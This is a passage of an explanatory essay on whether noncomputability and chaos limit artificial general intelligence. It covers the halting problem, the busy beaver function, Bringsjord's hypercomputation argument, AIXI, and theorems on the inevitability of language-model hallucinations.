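# Do noncomputability and dynamical systems set limits on artificial general intelligence?

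## What computability, chaos and general intelligence mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that matches people across most intellectual tasks. Some philosophers, mathematicians and computer scientists argue that nobody can build one, or that mathematics or physics would limit what it could do. Their arguments draw on computability theory and dynamical systems theory. Computability theory, which dates from the 1930s, is the study of which problems a step-by-step procedure can solve, and it includes proofs that no such procedure exists for some problems. Dynamical systems theory is the study of how things change over time under a fixed rule. It includes chaos, which can ruin a forecast even when the forecaster knows the rule exactly.

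### Turing machines

In 1936 the British mathematician Alan Turing described an imaginary device that makes the idea of a step-by-step procedure exact. The device has a tape divided into squares that each hold one symbol, a head that scans one square at a time, and a finite number of internal states. For each combination of state and scanned symbol, a finite table of rules specifies the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* gives an example with two states. In state 1 the machine writes 0, moves one square to the right and enters state 2; in state 2 it writes 1, moves right and returns to state 1. On a blank tape it writes 010101 and continues the pattern for ever. Another machine in the same entry adds any two whole numbers, represented as blocks of 1s, with only four states and a halting state.

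A function is computable if some Turing machine produces the right output for every input. Addition is computable, and so is the function that gives the nth digit of π. Turing designed a universal machine, which reads the rule table of any other Turing machine from its tape and carries out those rules. An ordinary computer is roughly a universal machine with limited memory.

Turing deliberately set no limit on his machine's tape or running time. If a function is noncomputable, then giving the same kind of computer more memory or time will not help. Noncomputable cases must exist because all programs can be put in a numbered list, while the real numbers cannot, as Georg Cantor proved in 1874. There are therefore real numbers whose digits no program can write out.

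### The halting problem

Cantor's counting argument gives no example of a noncomputable problem that anyone would care about, but the halting problem is one. It is the problem of deciding, for any program and any input, whether the program ever stops. Rapaport (2022), a philosopher and computer scientist, points out in *Will AI Succeed?*, a defence of the possibility of AI, that a solution would be useful to programmers, who would like to know about an endless loop before they run the code. No solution exists, and the proof is short.

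1. Suppose that a program H solves the problem. Given the text of any program P and any input, H always finishes, and it correctly outputs either "stops" or "runs for ever".
2. Use H to write a new program, D. Given the text of a program P, D first runs H to find out what P does when its input is P's own text.
3. If H outputs "stops", D goes into an endless loop. If H outputs "runs for ever", D stops.
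4. Now run D on its own text.
5. If D stops, H must have output "runs for ever" about D, because D stops in no other case. H was wrong.
6. If D runs for ever, H must have output "stops" about D. H was wrong again.
7. H is therefore wrong about D whatever D does, which contradicts step 1. No such H exists.

This is a diagonal argument, which takes any candidate on a list and builds a case on which that candidate fails. Turing's 1936 version concerned a slightly different question, whether a machine will go on printing digits for ever. He showed that the supposed decision machine fails when given its own description number. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997), the halting problem in its present form came from the logician Martin Davis in the early 1950s.

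The theorem rules out a checker that always finishes and is right about every program. A checker can still be right about most ordinary programs, or sometimes give up, and a programmer can always extend it to cover the D that defeated it, though a new D will defeat the extended one. "Undecidable" describes a whole class of questions, and some machine can answer any single question in the class. For one program and one input, either a program that just prints "stops" or one that just prints "runs for ever" is correct, even if nobody knows which.

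### The Church–Turing thesis and its physical version

In Turing's time, a "computer" was a clerk who calculated by rule, and Turing modelled his machine on such a clerk. Logicians call a method effective if it consists of finitely many exact instructions, finishes in finitely many steps, needs no equipment beyond pencil and paper, and requires no insight from the person following it. The Church–Turing thesis is the claim that a Turing machine can carry out every calculation that has an effective method. The logician Alonzo Church independently reached an equivalent claim using a quite different formalism. Several other definitions from the same period also turned out to define exactly the same functions, which is part of the evidence for the thesis. Copeland and Shagrir (2019), in *The Church-Turing Thesis*, consider the historical arguments more than sufficient to establish it, though not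 a mathematical proof. Some logicians think a proof is possible.

The physical Church–Turing thesis is that a Turing machine can compute whatever any physical process can compute. It does not follow from the original 1936 thesis, which Turing supported with facts about people doing calculations, such as the limit on how many symbols a person can take in at a glance. His argument does not cover physical processes such as thunderstorms, and it may not cover what a brain does when a person is not calculating. Whether every process in nature is computable depends on the laws of physics, so the physical thesis is a conjecture about nature. Copeland (2017), in *Physical Uncomputability*, calls the inference from the 1936 thesis to the physical one faulty and holds that the computability of the physical world is an open question.

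The physical thesis also comes in several strengths. The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini, in *The Physical Church-Turing Thesis* (2006), separates a modest form, which covers only functions that are physically computable, from a bold form, which covers anything a physical system can do. Copeland and Shagrir add a "super-bold" form, on which a Turing machine can calculate every physical aspect of the behaviour of every physical system. The difference between bold and super-bold matters because a process can be computable while some questions about its whole future are not. For example, a universal Turing machine can simulate any program step by step, but no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop. Copeland and Shagrir know of no evidence that even the super-bold form is false in the actual universe, but they think it is premature to call it true.

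Both sides of the AGI debate have tried to draw more from the 1936 thesis than it supports. The philosopher John Searle, a critic of strong claims for AI, wrote in 1992 that Church's thesis makes it trivially true that a digital computer can simulate the brain. That conclusion needs the bold physical thesis, which depends on physics. The halting problem is no evidence that brains can do anything a Turing machine cannot, because it is a theorem about Turing machines and does not concern brains.

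### Dynamical systems and chaos

A dynamical system is a set of possible states, called its phase space, together with a rule for how the state changes over time. The state of a swinging pendulum is given by two numbers, its angle and its speed of rotation, so its phase space is two-dimensional, and its motion traces a path through that space. Describing a brain with one number per neuron would require a phase space of tens of billions of dimensions. A Turing machine is also a dynamical system. Its state consists of the contents of the tape, the position of the head and the internal state, and its table of instructions is the rule. The theories of computation and dynamics therefore overlap, and some limits on one also apply to the other.

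Chaos is deterministic behaviour in which tiny differences in the starting state grow exponentially. A simple example is a rule that doubles a number between 0 and 1, drops anything before the decimal point, and repeats. Starting from 0.3, it gives 0.6, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8, 0.6. If a second sequence starts one billionth away from the first, the gap doubles at each step. After about thirty steps the gap is as wide as the whole range, so the first sequence no longer helps predict the second, even though the rule involves no randomness. The Lyapunov exponent measures the average rate of this growth.

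In a chaotic system, small differences between states grow exponentially, but the states stay within a bounded region. Paths that separate must therefore also fold back among one another, and two states that were once neighbours can end up anywhere in the region. Exponential growth alone does not make a system chaotic. Compound interest also multiplies small differences between deposits, but banks forecast balances easily.

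### Noncomputable, intractable, unpredictable, not yet modelled

Arguments against AGI often slide between four kinds of difficulty, each with its own cause and its own possible remedy.

A problem is noncomputable if no procedure can solve it, however much time and memory are available. An app store would have to solve one such problem, the halting problem, to build a tool that could tell, for every possible program, whether it would ever freeze in an endless loop. The theorem that no such tool can exist assumes unlimited memory. A real phone has finitely many possible states, and a program that takes no outside input must be in a loop if it returns to an earlier state, so a larger computer could in principle detect any endless loop by waiting for a repeat. For real devices the problem is therefore intractable rather than noncomputable, because a phone with n bits of memory has 2ⁿ possible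 states, and waiting for a repeat could take far longer than the phone would last.

Intractable problems are computable, but the time needed to solve them grows impractically fast as they get larger. A van driver can make 20 deliveries in about 2.4 billion billion different orders, and a computer checking a billion orders a second would need about 77 years to find the shortest route by trying them all. With 25 deliveries, it would need about 490 million years. Better methods can often handle far more deliveries, but nobody knows one that is guaranteed to find the shortest route quickly in every case. Intractability can also depend on the hardware. Peter Shor's algorithm lets a quantum computer factorise large numbers much faster than the best known method for ordinary computers. Copeland and Shagrir consider this a possible, though contested, counterexample to the assumption that a standard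 computer can efficiently imitate any reasonable kind of computation.

Nobody can predict whether it will rain on a particular afternoon two months from now. Nobody can measure today's atmosphere precisely enough, and chaos magnifies the measurement error, which more computing power cannot correct. Forecasters have equations for the air and computers that can step them forward, so neither computability nor computing time is the main obstacle.

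The fourth difficulty is that nobody has yet found the right model. For most of the twentieth century, people could recognise their friends in photographs but no one could write down a rule for doing it, and today phones can do it. Rapaport gives the older example of a physicist working before Newton and Leibniz invented calculus, who could have surveyed every known mathematical method, found that none explained the motion of the planets, and concluded that no method ever would. He uses it against Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith, a computer scientist and a philosopher who argue that no machine can converse as humans do. As he reconstructs their argument, they conclude that all possible methods must fail because all current ones do, which is invalid without the further premise that there can be no other methods.

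These categories are easy to merge. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, a survey by Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025), sorts objections to conscious digital machines. It separates the claim that consciousness is noncomputable from the claim that it is computable but requires too many computing resources, yet it cites the same work by Landgrebe and Smith under both. An author may hold both views, but the first needs a proof and the second needs an estimate of the resources required.

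### Two readings of AGI

AGI can mean a machine that does what people can do, by whatever means, or one that reproduces the human mind, with the same inner organisation or even the same physical dynamics. Both meanings have roots in the 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth summer project, which gave AI its name. Its opening conjecture was that a precise enough description of every feature of intelligence would let a machine simulate it, but near the end the proposers asked only for machines that behave in ways we would call intelligent in a human. Rapaport argues against making reproduction the goal. He sees no reason why machine cognition should have to work as brains do, since aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings.

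A proof that general intelligence is impossible on the second reading, copying a mind, need not rule it out on the first, matching the mind's performance. A perfect copy would perform as well as the original, but other designs might too. Campero and colleagues illustrate this with bubble sort and merge sort, two different procedures that put the same lists in the same order. A machine that could never run bubble sort might still sort perfectly well. To extend the proof from copying to performance, a critic has to show that the part that can't be copied affects what people can do, and that nothing else could have the same effect.

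Noncomputability is especially hard to use as an argument that machines cannot match human performance. Every finite list of questions and answers is computable, because a program can store it. A human life contains a finite number of exchanges, so for any given person, some program would in principle give the same answers from birth to death. The practical objection to such a program is intractability, because its table of answers would be hopelessly large and nobody would know how to fill it in. A critic who argues from strict noncomputability has to make claims about what people could do over an unlimited range of cases, and nobody has ever observed a person handling an unlimited range.

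### What an argument against AGI has to establish

To exclude AGI in the sense of performance, an argument needs three premises:

1. General intelligence requires a certain capacity.
2. People have that capacity.
3. No machine can have it.

The halting problem supplies a strong third premise if the capacity is deciding for every program whether it stops, and the machines are Turing machines. The argument then fails at the second premise, because people are intelligent without having a general method for the halting problem either. For example, a program could search the even numbers above 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes, and stop if it finds one. Whether it stops depends on Goldbach's conjecture, which mathematicians worked on for more than two and a half centuries without settling. A limit that applies equally to people and machines does not prevent machines from doing anything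 that people can do. Gödel's theorem, that any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic leaves some arithmetical truths unproved, has attracted attention in this debate because some philosophers think it shows that people escape a limit on machines.

Arguments against AGI that appeal to biological capacities tend to be weakest in their first premise, that intelligence requires those capacities. People metabolise, reproduce and strive to survive. Rapaport doubts that these things are beyond machines, but he also asks why cognition should need them. Anyone who argues against AGI on these grounds has to answer that question.

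The third premise has to be a claim about what machines cannot do, and a list of their failures so far does not establish that. Rapaport holds that only a mathematical or logical proof could show cognition to be noncomputable. This seems right, but a critic could still make a weaker case that would matter to engineers by showing that every way of matching people would take more resources than anyone could provide. It also matters which machines the premise covers. Campero and colleagues note that if brains turned out to depend on continuous physical quantities that no digital computer can handle, that would count against strictly digital systems but leave open neuromorphic ones, whose hardware works more like nervous tissue.

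A stricter definition of AGI can make an impossibility proof easy. If the machine must answer every well-posed mathematical question without error, no machine can qualify because the halting problem is undecidable, but no human mathematician has met that standard either.

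## Problems no algorithm can solve, and the ideal agent that would have to solve them

An agent that has to act cannot wait for ever. Suppose a robot starts a program that will print a plan when it finishes, and an hour passes with no output. The program may need one more second, or it may be in an endless loop. Because the halting problem is undecidable, no algorithm can determine which is true for every program the robot might run. The robot therefore has to choose a deadline, and it risks abandoning programs that were about to finish if the deadline is too short, or wasting time on programs that never will if it is too long. The busy beaver function would give exactly the right deadlines, but no algorithm can compute it.

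### The busy beaver function

The mathematician Tibor Radó introduced the busy beaver function in 1962 as a very simple example of something noncomputable. Some Turing machines with n states and two symbols, 0 and 1, halt when started on a tape of 0s, and the rest run forever. S(n) is the number of steps that the longest-running halting machine takes. Radó also defined Σ(n), the largest number of 1s that any halting machine leaves on its tape.

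S(n) has a definite value for every n, because there are only finitely many n-state machines. But no program can compute S(n) for every n.

1. Suppose that some program computes S(n) for every n.
2. Given any machine with n states, use that program to find S(n), and run the machine for S(n) steps.
3. If the machine has halted by then, answer "stops". If it has not, it has outlasted every n-state machine that halts, so answer "runs for ever".
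4. This method solves the halting problem for all machines that start on a blank tape. The blank-tape version is as hard as the general one, because a machine can begin by writing any input it needs.
5. No program solves the halting problem, so no program computes S(n) for every n.

The proof also works with any number larger than S(n), because running a machine for longer than necessary still shows whether it halts. No program can therefore compute even an upper bound on S(n) for every n, and S grows faster than any function that a program can compute. Whatever formula the robot uses to set a deadline, such as 2ⁿ steps for a program with n states, some programs that halt will take longer.

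### From one state to five

Mathematicians have nonetheless proved the first five values: S(1) = 1, S(2) = 6, S(3) = 21, S(4) = 107 and S(5) = 47,176,870. They have often been too pessimistic about proving the next one. In 1963 Radó called the four-state case "entirely hopeless", but Allen Brady published a proof twenty years later. In 1990 Brady wrongly predicted that nobody would ever prove the five-state value.

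In 1989, Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps. Anyone can confirm that by running it. It was harder to prove that every other five-state machine either halts within that many steps or never halts. Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025) describe in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* how an online collaboration, most of whose contributors had no academic post, proved this.

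There are about 16.7 trillion five-state machines, but many differ only in the names of their states or in rules they never use. Removing these duplicates left 181,385,789. The collaborators wrote programs called deciders that each recognise some kinds of endless behaviour. A typical decider looks for a set of situations that includes the machine's start, contains no halting situation and has no way out. If it finds one, the machine can never halt. No decider works on every machine, and thirteen machines needed individual proofs. One of these runs for more than 5.41 × 10⁵¹ steps before it settles into a loop.

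In the spring of 2024, a contributor under the pseudonym mxdys released a complete proof in Coq, a program that checks every logical step of a proof. The Coq version goes through all 181 million machines, so readers don't have to trust that the collaborators covered every one. The check takes about 45 minutes on 13 processor cores. The ACM Symposium on Theory of Computing has since accepted the paper, according to the February 2026 issue of *TMBR*, the collaboration's monthly newsletter on the bbchallenge wiki.

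For a robot whose programs are all five-state machines starting on a blank tape, the deadline is known. The robot should give up on a program that is still running after 47,176,870 steps, which an ordinary computer can run easily.

### The six-state case

With six states, no such deadline would be practical. The record for the longest known run of a halting machine dates from June 2025, and mathematicians can only write its length with towers of powers. A tower of three tens is 10 to the power 10¹⁰, a 1 followed by ten billion zeros. The bbchallenge wiki's *BB(6)* gives the record as a tower of tens whose height is a second tower of tens, and the height of that second tower is a third, about eight tens high. To prove that this machine halts, contributors worked out rules that skip enormous numbers of steps at once.

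The search has to cover about 33 billion six-state machines. On 30 October 2026, according to the wiki, 1,303 of them were still undecided, or 608 if machines with equivalent behaviour count as one. Several of these are hard to decide because they carry out calculations similar to the one in the Collatz conjecture, which has remained unproven for decades. The conjecture is that any positive whole number will eventually reach 1 if you keep applying the same rule, which is to halve the number if it is even, and triple it and add one if it is odd.

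Contributors found one of these machines in June 2024 and named it Antihydra. Its behaviour comes down to a sequence that starts at 8. Each even number x is followed by 3x/2 and each odd number x by (3x − 1)/2, which gives 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, 135 and so on. Antihydra halts if the odd numbers so far ever outnumber the even ones by more than two to one. This looks extremely unlikely, because even and odd numbers seem to turn up about equally often. Blanchard and colleagues report an estimated probability of about 5 in 10 to the power 224,394,395. But that estimate treats the sequence as random, and nobody has proved that Antihydra never halts.

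An agent could safely bet that Antihydra runs for ever. For most of the other Collatz-like machines, one outcome is also much more likely than the other, but the wiki lists one that contributors gave a two-in-five chance of halting. So an agent can often act sensibly on a question it cannot settle, though sometimes the odds are too close to even to help much.

With more states, machines can soon encode famous open problems. Programmers have built a 25-state machine that halts only if Goldbach's conjecture is false, so proving the value of S(25) would settle the conjecture. A 748-state machine halts only if it finds a contradiction in ZF, a standard set of axioms from which mathematicians can prove most of their theorems. If ZF is consistent, Gödel's theorem implies that it cannot prove its own consistency, so nobody can prove the value of S(748) from its axioms. The computer scientist Scott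 Aaronson conjectures that ZF cannot settle even S(20). Blanchard and colleagues follow what they call a tradition in the field by predicting that nobody will ever prove the value of S(6).

### Bringsjord's argument that minds can do better

The philosopher and cognitive scientist Selmer Bringsjord thinks that people can compute the busy beaver function, although no machine can. In *A new Gödelian argument for hypercomputing minds based on the busy beaver problem* (2006), he and his colleagues argue that human minds hypercompute, meaning that they compute functions that no Turing machine can. They call the argument "formidable, not conclusive". Joachim Hertel, a supporter who has worked on the five-state problem, lays out its structure in *Hypercomputing Minds* (2020). The full argument runs as follows.

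1. If the human mind can compute Σ(n), it can eventually compute Σ(n + 1).
2. People have computed Σ(1).
3. The human mind can therefore eventually compute Σ(n) for every n.
4. No Turing machine can do that.
5. The human mind is therefore not a Turing machine.

Step 4 is a theorem, and step 3 follows from the first two. The argument depends on step 1. Step 1 may seem plausible because people have moved from each value to the next, up to five, but a program can store those values and any others that people ever prove.

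The way people reached the fifth value doesn't support the argument either. Coq accepts a proof only if each step follows fixed rules, so a program could list every string of symbols in order of length, have Coq check each one, and eventually find the same proof. That search would take far longer than anyone could wait, but a Turing machine could do it. Hertel offers his own work on the five-state machines as a small piece of evidence for hypercomputing minds, but it is better evidence for what programs can do. His method was a program that spotted patterns in the tapes and constructed proofs automatically, and it dealt with 1,468,620 of the 1,676,482 machines that he had left.

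Kellett (2005) made a more direct claim in *A Multi-Faceted Attack on the Busy Beaver Problem*, a master's thesis that Bringsjord supervised. He studied a variant in which a machine can write or move in one step but not both. His program could not decide whether 98 of the five-state machines halt. He and his colleagues looked at diagrams of the machines' tapes, saw patterns that would continue for ever, and concluded that none of the 98 halts. Kellett holds that such visual reasoning cannot be reduced to manipulating symbols, and that he and his colleagues therefore "cracked" Σ(5) by means beyond any Turing machine.

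Kellett showed that people could do something his program could not. To extend this to all programs, he would need a reason why nobody could write a better one. He sorted most of the 98 into types, such as counters that work in base 3, and a programmer could begin a better program by turning each clearly described type into a new test. In the standard version of the problem, people also had to find proofs for the thirteen machines that no decider could settle. Coq then checked all thirteen proofs, including one of almost 7,000 lines, so the finished arguments consist of symbols even if their discoverers thought in pictures.

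The six-state case makes step 1 harder to accept. If the step is true, people will eventually find out whether Antihydra halts, and to reach 748 states they will have to go beyond the axioms of ZF. A defender might reply that people can think of new axioms. Gödel, whose remarks inspired Bringsjord's argument, suggested that a developing mind might pass through more and more states without limit. But if the person may grow without limit, the machine should be allowed to as well. A series of larger and larger programs, each storing one more correct value, also covers every n. Somebody would have to find those values, but the argument does not explain how people would find them either.

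Bringsjord has also defended human hypercomputation on the podcast Multiverses. Rapaport, who planned a book-length debate with him, replies that no argument that cognition is noncomputable is as generally accepted as the halting theorem. Work on the six-state busy beaver problem does not suggest that people have an ability that computers lack. According to the bbchallenge wiki, AI tools have contributed more to work on the last thousand or so undecided Turing machines than they did to the five-state proof.

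### AIXI, an agent that considers every program

The busy beaver function shows what happens when an agent has to judge one program at a time. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter has described an ideal agent, AIXI, that would have to judge all programs at once. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) argues that AIXI is the most intelligent unbiased agent possible. He started from the observation that with unlimited computing power, perfect chess would be easy, but we still wouldn't know how to build a machine that can drive a car, because nobody has stated that problem exactly. He proposed AIXI as an exact statement of the goal of AI.

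AIXI combines a theory of prediction with a theory of decision. The theory of prediction comes from Ray Solomonoff, who in the 1960s asked how to forecast the next item in a sequence without knowing anything about its source. His answer was to treat every computer program as a hypothesis, and to give more weight to shorter programs. If x is the sequence so far, its weight is

M(x) = the sum of 2^(−ℓ(p)) over all programs p whose output begins with x,

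where ℓ(p) is the length of p in bits. A technical condition on the programs keeps the total from exceeding 1. Each extra bit halves a program's weight, so a program that is ten bits longer than another counts for 1,024 times less. Suppose the sequence so far is 0101010101. A very short program prints 01 over and over. A program that prints 01 five times and then switches to 0s needs extra instructions, so Solomonoff's method strongly favours 01 as the continuation. Whenever a new digit arrives, the method discards the programs that got it wrong and keeps the weights of the others in proportion. If some program generates the sequence, the predictions soon become very good.

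The theory of decision concerns an agent that takes turns with its environment. In each turn the agent performs an action and then receives an observation and a reward, which is a number. A policy is a rule that specifies an action for every possible history. If the agent knows how likely each environment is, the best policy is the one with the highest expected total reward. AIXI does not know this, so it uses Solomonoff's weights instead. It chooses the policy that maximises

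the sum of 2^(−ℓ(q)) × (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_m) over all environment programs q,

where r₁ to r_m are the rewards that the policy would earn in q over the agent's lifetime of m turns. After each turn it drops every q that conflicts with what has happened.

For example, suppose that only two programs are left and one is three bits shorter than the other, so the shorter one has eight times the weight. In the environment the shorter program describes, pulling the left lever earns a reward of 1 and pulling the right lever earns nothing. In the other environment, the left lever earns nothing and the right lever earns 10. The left lever's expected reward is 8/9 and the right lever's is 10/9, so in its last turn AIXI would pull the right lever, although it assigns a probability of 8/9 to that lever earning nothing.

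### Why AIXI is noncomputable, and by how much

To apply its rule, AIXI has to determine which programs agree with the history so far. Many programs will have produced part of the right output and then stopped producing any. Each may be about to continue correctly or may be in an endless loop, and determining which is the halting problem again. A computer could run all programs side by side and add up the weights of those that have matched the history. The total would rise towards the true one, but the computer could never determine how much was still missing, because a short program with a large weight might match only after a time that no computable function can bound in advance.

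AIXI is noncomputable because it has to account for every environment that any program could produce. Hutter points out that if the environment is known and the lifetime, actions and observations are all finite, one can find the best policy by checking every possible behaviour. That problem is computable, though often intractable.

Hutter also described AIXItl, a version that a computer could run in principle. It considers only programs of at most l bits that use at most t steps per turn. It first looks for proofs that these programs never overestimate the reward they will earn. Each turn, it runs all the programs that have such a proof and follows the one that predicts the highest reward. Hutter shows that this agent is at least as good, in a sense that he defines, as any other agent within the same limits.

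AIXItl needs a computing time of about t × 2^l for every turn. If l is 100 bits, a program can be only about as long as a twelve-letter word, but there are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ candidates. A computer that performed a billion billion steps a second would need about 40,000 years to run each candidate for a single step. AIXItl therefore replaces a noncomputable problem with one that is computable but intractable. Its computing time is not an estimate of what a better-designed agent would need.

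In *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015), Jan Leike and Hutter examined how noncomputable AIXI is. Some noncomputable problems are limit computable, meaning that a program can keep revising its guess until it settles on the right answer, but can't always signal that its answer is final. The halting problem is limit computable because we can guess that a program will run forever and change the guess if it stops. The busy beaver function is also limit computable, because a computer can run all n-state machines side by side and report the longest halting run so far.

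Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), explains that a version of Solomonoff's method whose probabilities add up to 1 is limit computable, but AIXI in its usual form is not. The extra difficulty comes from choosing between actions. If two actions have exactly the same expected reward, which one looks better may keep changing as the estimates improve, and the choice may never settle. Leike and Hutter found that the choice becomes limit computable if the agent accepts an action whose expected reward is within a small fixed amount of the best. The agent can then keep its current choice until another looks clearly better, so it switches only finitely many times. This result depends on how the formula defines future reward. With the definition Hutter used in 2005, even a nearly best action is not limit computable.

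Limit computability is of little use to an agent with a deadline, because the agent must act on its current guess and cannot compute how long it would have to wait for a good one.

### Perfect generality and human generality

A simpler argument shows that no computable agent could be good at everything. For any agent that follows a fixed program and chooses between two buttons, we can build an environment that runs a copy of the agent, predicts which button it will press, and rewards only the other one. The agent never earns a reward, while one that always pressed the other button would earn it every time. The environment is also a program, so every such agent fails completely in at least one computable environment. The argument doesn't extend to AIXI, but only because no program can run a copy of it.

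If AGI meant success in every computable environment, it would therefore be impossible. But people do not succeed in every environment either. A short program can generate the digits of π from the billionth place onwards, and AIXI would soon predict them. A person who saw them on a screen would think they were random. A casino could use them to run its roulette wheel without risk from customers who did not know where the digits came from.

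To argue from AIXI against human-level AI, one would have to show that people get their abilities by doing something close to what AIXI does, and that computable agents fall well short of AIXI in the environments where people do well. The theorems on AIXI prove only that nobody can compute the best action, or in some versions a nearly best one, for an agent that rules out no program in advance. People rule out a great deal in advance. For example, someone who walks into an unfamiliar kitchen expects water from the tap and cold food in the fridge, without considering every program that could have produced the room. These expectations would mislead her in a kitchen built to defeat them, but they are good enough for making breakfast in almost any other.

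## Theorems that derive limits on AI systems from undecidability

An agent will fail in an environment that runs a copy of it and rewards only the choice it doesn't make, however good the agent is elsewhere. Since 2024 several authors have applied this kind of construction, or other results about what programs can compute, to language models and AI systems in general. How much each theorem bears on AGI depends largely on its definition of error, trust, creativity or safety.

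### Language models that must sometimes be wrong

Language models, the programs behind chatbots, sometimes produce plausible falsehoods called hallucinations. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) concludes that no improvement could eliminate them completely.

In this proof, a language model is a program that takes any string of text and always finishes with another string as its answer. It can have any architecture and train on any number of examples. A function f defines the truth by assigning exactly one correct answer to every string. A model hallucinates with respect to f if, at every stage of its training, it answers at least one string differently from f. The proof is a diagonal argument.

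1. Take any set of models that a program can list. Put every model at every stage of its training into one numbered list, h₀, h₁, h₂ and so on. Number all possible strings as s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on.
2. For each number i, find the answer that hᵢ gives to sᵢ.
3. Define f(sᵢ) as some other string, such as the next one in the numbering.
4. Every hᵢ is then wrong about sᵢ.

Making f(sᵢ) differ from the answers of all the models from h₀ to hᵢ gives each model infinitely many errors, because it is then wrong about every string from its own number onwards. The list can include every language model that anyone has proposed, because they all run in polynomial time and a program can list all polynomial-time functions. The theorem also applies to any single model, which is a list of one.

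The construction does not depend on what the strings mean. If s₀ is "What is the capital of France?" and h₀ answers "Paris", then f's answer is something other than "Paris". *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, a 2025 paper that restates the theorem, acknowledges that the proof needs a truth defined outside the listed models. A program can compute f by running the relevant listed model and changing its answer, and that program is itself a language model that never errs by f's standard, though it is not on the list. The theorem therefore shows that no single model or training procedure suits every possible truth. Xu and colleagues argue that their formal world is part of the real one, so real models must hallucinate too. But this shows only that any given model fails on some task, which may be one that nobody would ever set.

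People cannot meet the standard either. Suppose someone tries to learn f from examples. After each example she gives an answer for the next string, and the correct answer is always different from hers. She is wrong every time, even if her brain does something noncomputable, because the argument only requires that she answer before she sees the correct answer.

### Abstaining, and making errors rare

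Under Xu and colleagues' definition, "I don't know" is usually wrong because each string has a single correct answer, though most users would much prefer it to a false answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, point out that if abstaining is not an error, a model that always outputs "I don't know" makes no errors. Such a model is useless, but a better one could answer when it has reliable information and abstain otherwise.

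The diagonal argument can be adapted to apply even to a model that always abstains. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025) covers models that assign probabilities to many possible answers, and it allows a question to have more than one correct answer. It assigns each model a question and defines the correct answers as all except the one to which the model gives the highest probability. If the model always abstains, "I don't know" is the only wrong answer to its question, and it is hard to think of a real question like that.

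A model can avoid error even on questions that mathematics cannot settle. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (Suzuki, He and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the continuum hypothesis, a claim about the sizes of infinite sets. The standard axioms of set theory neither prove nor refute it, and a model can correctly say so.

Suzuki and colleagues accept the negative theorem and strengthen it by proving that there is a single truth on which every computable model is wrong infinitely often. No program can compute this truth, because that program would be a model that is never wrong. But an infinite set of questions can have a very small probability. For example, suppose 99.99 per cent of the prompts that users type are shorter than some fixed length. Only finitely many prompts are that short, so a model could answer all of them correctly. Even if it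 were wrong about all of the infinitely many longer prompts, users would see an error at most once in 10,000 prompts. Suzuki and colleagues prove that with enough good training data, a suitable algorithm and some knowledge of how long prompts tend to be, the probability of a hallucination can be made as small as one likes. They conclude that hallucinations that cause practical trouble are due to the data or the algorithm, not the diagonal argument.

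"Enough" may be an enormous amount, however. The theorem assumes nothing about how the answers to different prompts are related, and without such an assumption, the answer to one prompt doesn't help predict the answer to another. There are about 4 × 10²⁸ strings of twenty letters and spaces, far too many for anyone to collect an answer to each. So the theorem guarantees that the task is possible, but it could still be intractable. Real questions are easier because their answers follow patterns, and a model's performance depends on how well it finds those patterns.

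Kalai and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, explain the errors of actual models without appealing to undecidability. In May 2025 they asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-source model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different wrong dates. Their explanation starts with a simpler task, telling valid statements from errors. Any language model can be used as a checker for this task by treating the statements it assigns a high probability as valid. So a model that rarely produced errors would also be a good checker. Where no checker can do well, as with birthdays that follow no pattern, the model must produce errors, at a rate of at least roughly twice the checker's error rate. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, a model that has completed only its first stage of training should get at least a fifth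 of birthdays wrong.

Later training could teach the model to abstain, but most tests discourage this by awarding one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A random guess at a birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average, which is more than abstaining earns. If wrong answers were penalized by one point, the same guess would lose almost a whole point on average. Kalai and colleagues want the main tests' scoring to change in this direction. They also asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. A very short program can count the letter correctly, so the limits of computation do not explain this error.

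General capability, like reliability, depends on which tasks a system meets and how often. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) defines AGI relative to a set of tasks, a distribution that specifies how often each task occurs, a way of scoring and a budget of resources. It concludes that no notion of general intelligence is independent of the distribution, and that a small change in the distribution can mean that a system no longer counts as AGI. It states that this is not an argument against progress in AI. The conclusion rules out claims of intelligence over all possible tasks, but a definition such as "matches people across most intellectual tasks" already refers to the tasks that people do, though it doesn't specify how much weight each should have.

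### Accurate, trusted and human-level

Allowing a system to abstain does not remove every limit. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, prove that no AI system can have all three of the properties in their title, which they define strictly:

- A system is accurate if it never gives a wrong answer, though it may abstain.
- A group of people trust a system if they assume that it is accurate.
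- A system reasons at human level if, whenever a person can provably solve a problem, the system has at least some chance of solving it too.

Their main example is program verification, which here means judging whether a program always finishes. In the simplest case, the system A always responds and gives the same response whenever it is given the same program. Let G be a program that runs A on G's own text. If A outputs "always finishes", G loops forever. If A outputs anything else, including "don't know", G stops.

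1. Suppose A outputs "always finishes" about G. G then loops for ever, so A is wrong. An accurate system therefore never outputs this about G.
2. A must output something else, so G stops.
3. Anyone who trusts A can follow these two steps and so prove that G always finishes.
4. A cannot give that answer, so there is a problem that people can provably solve and A cannot. A does not reason at human level.

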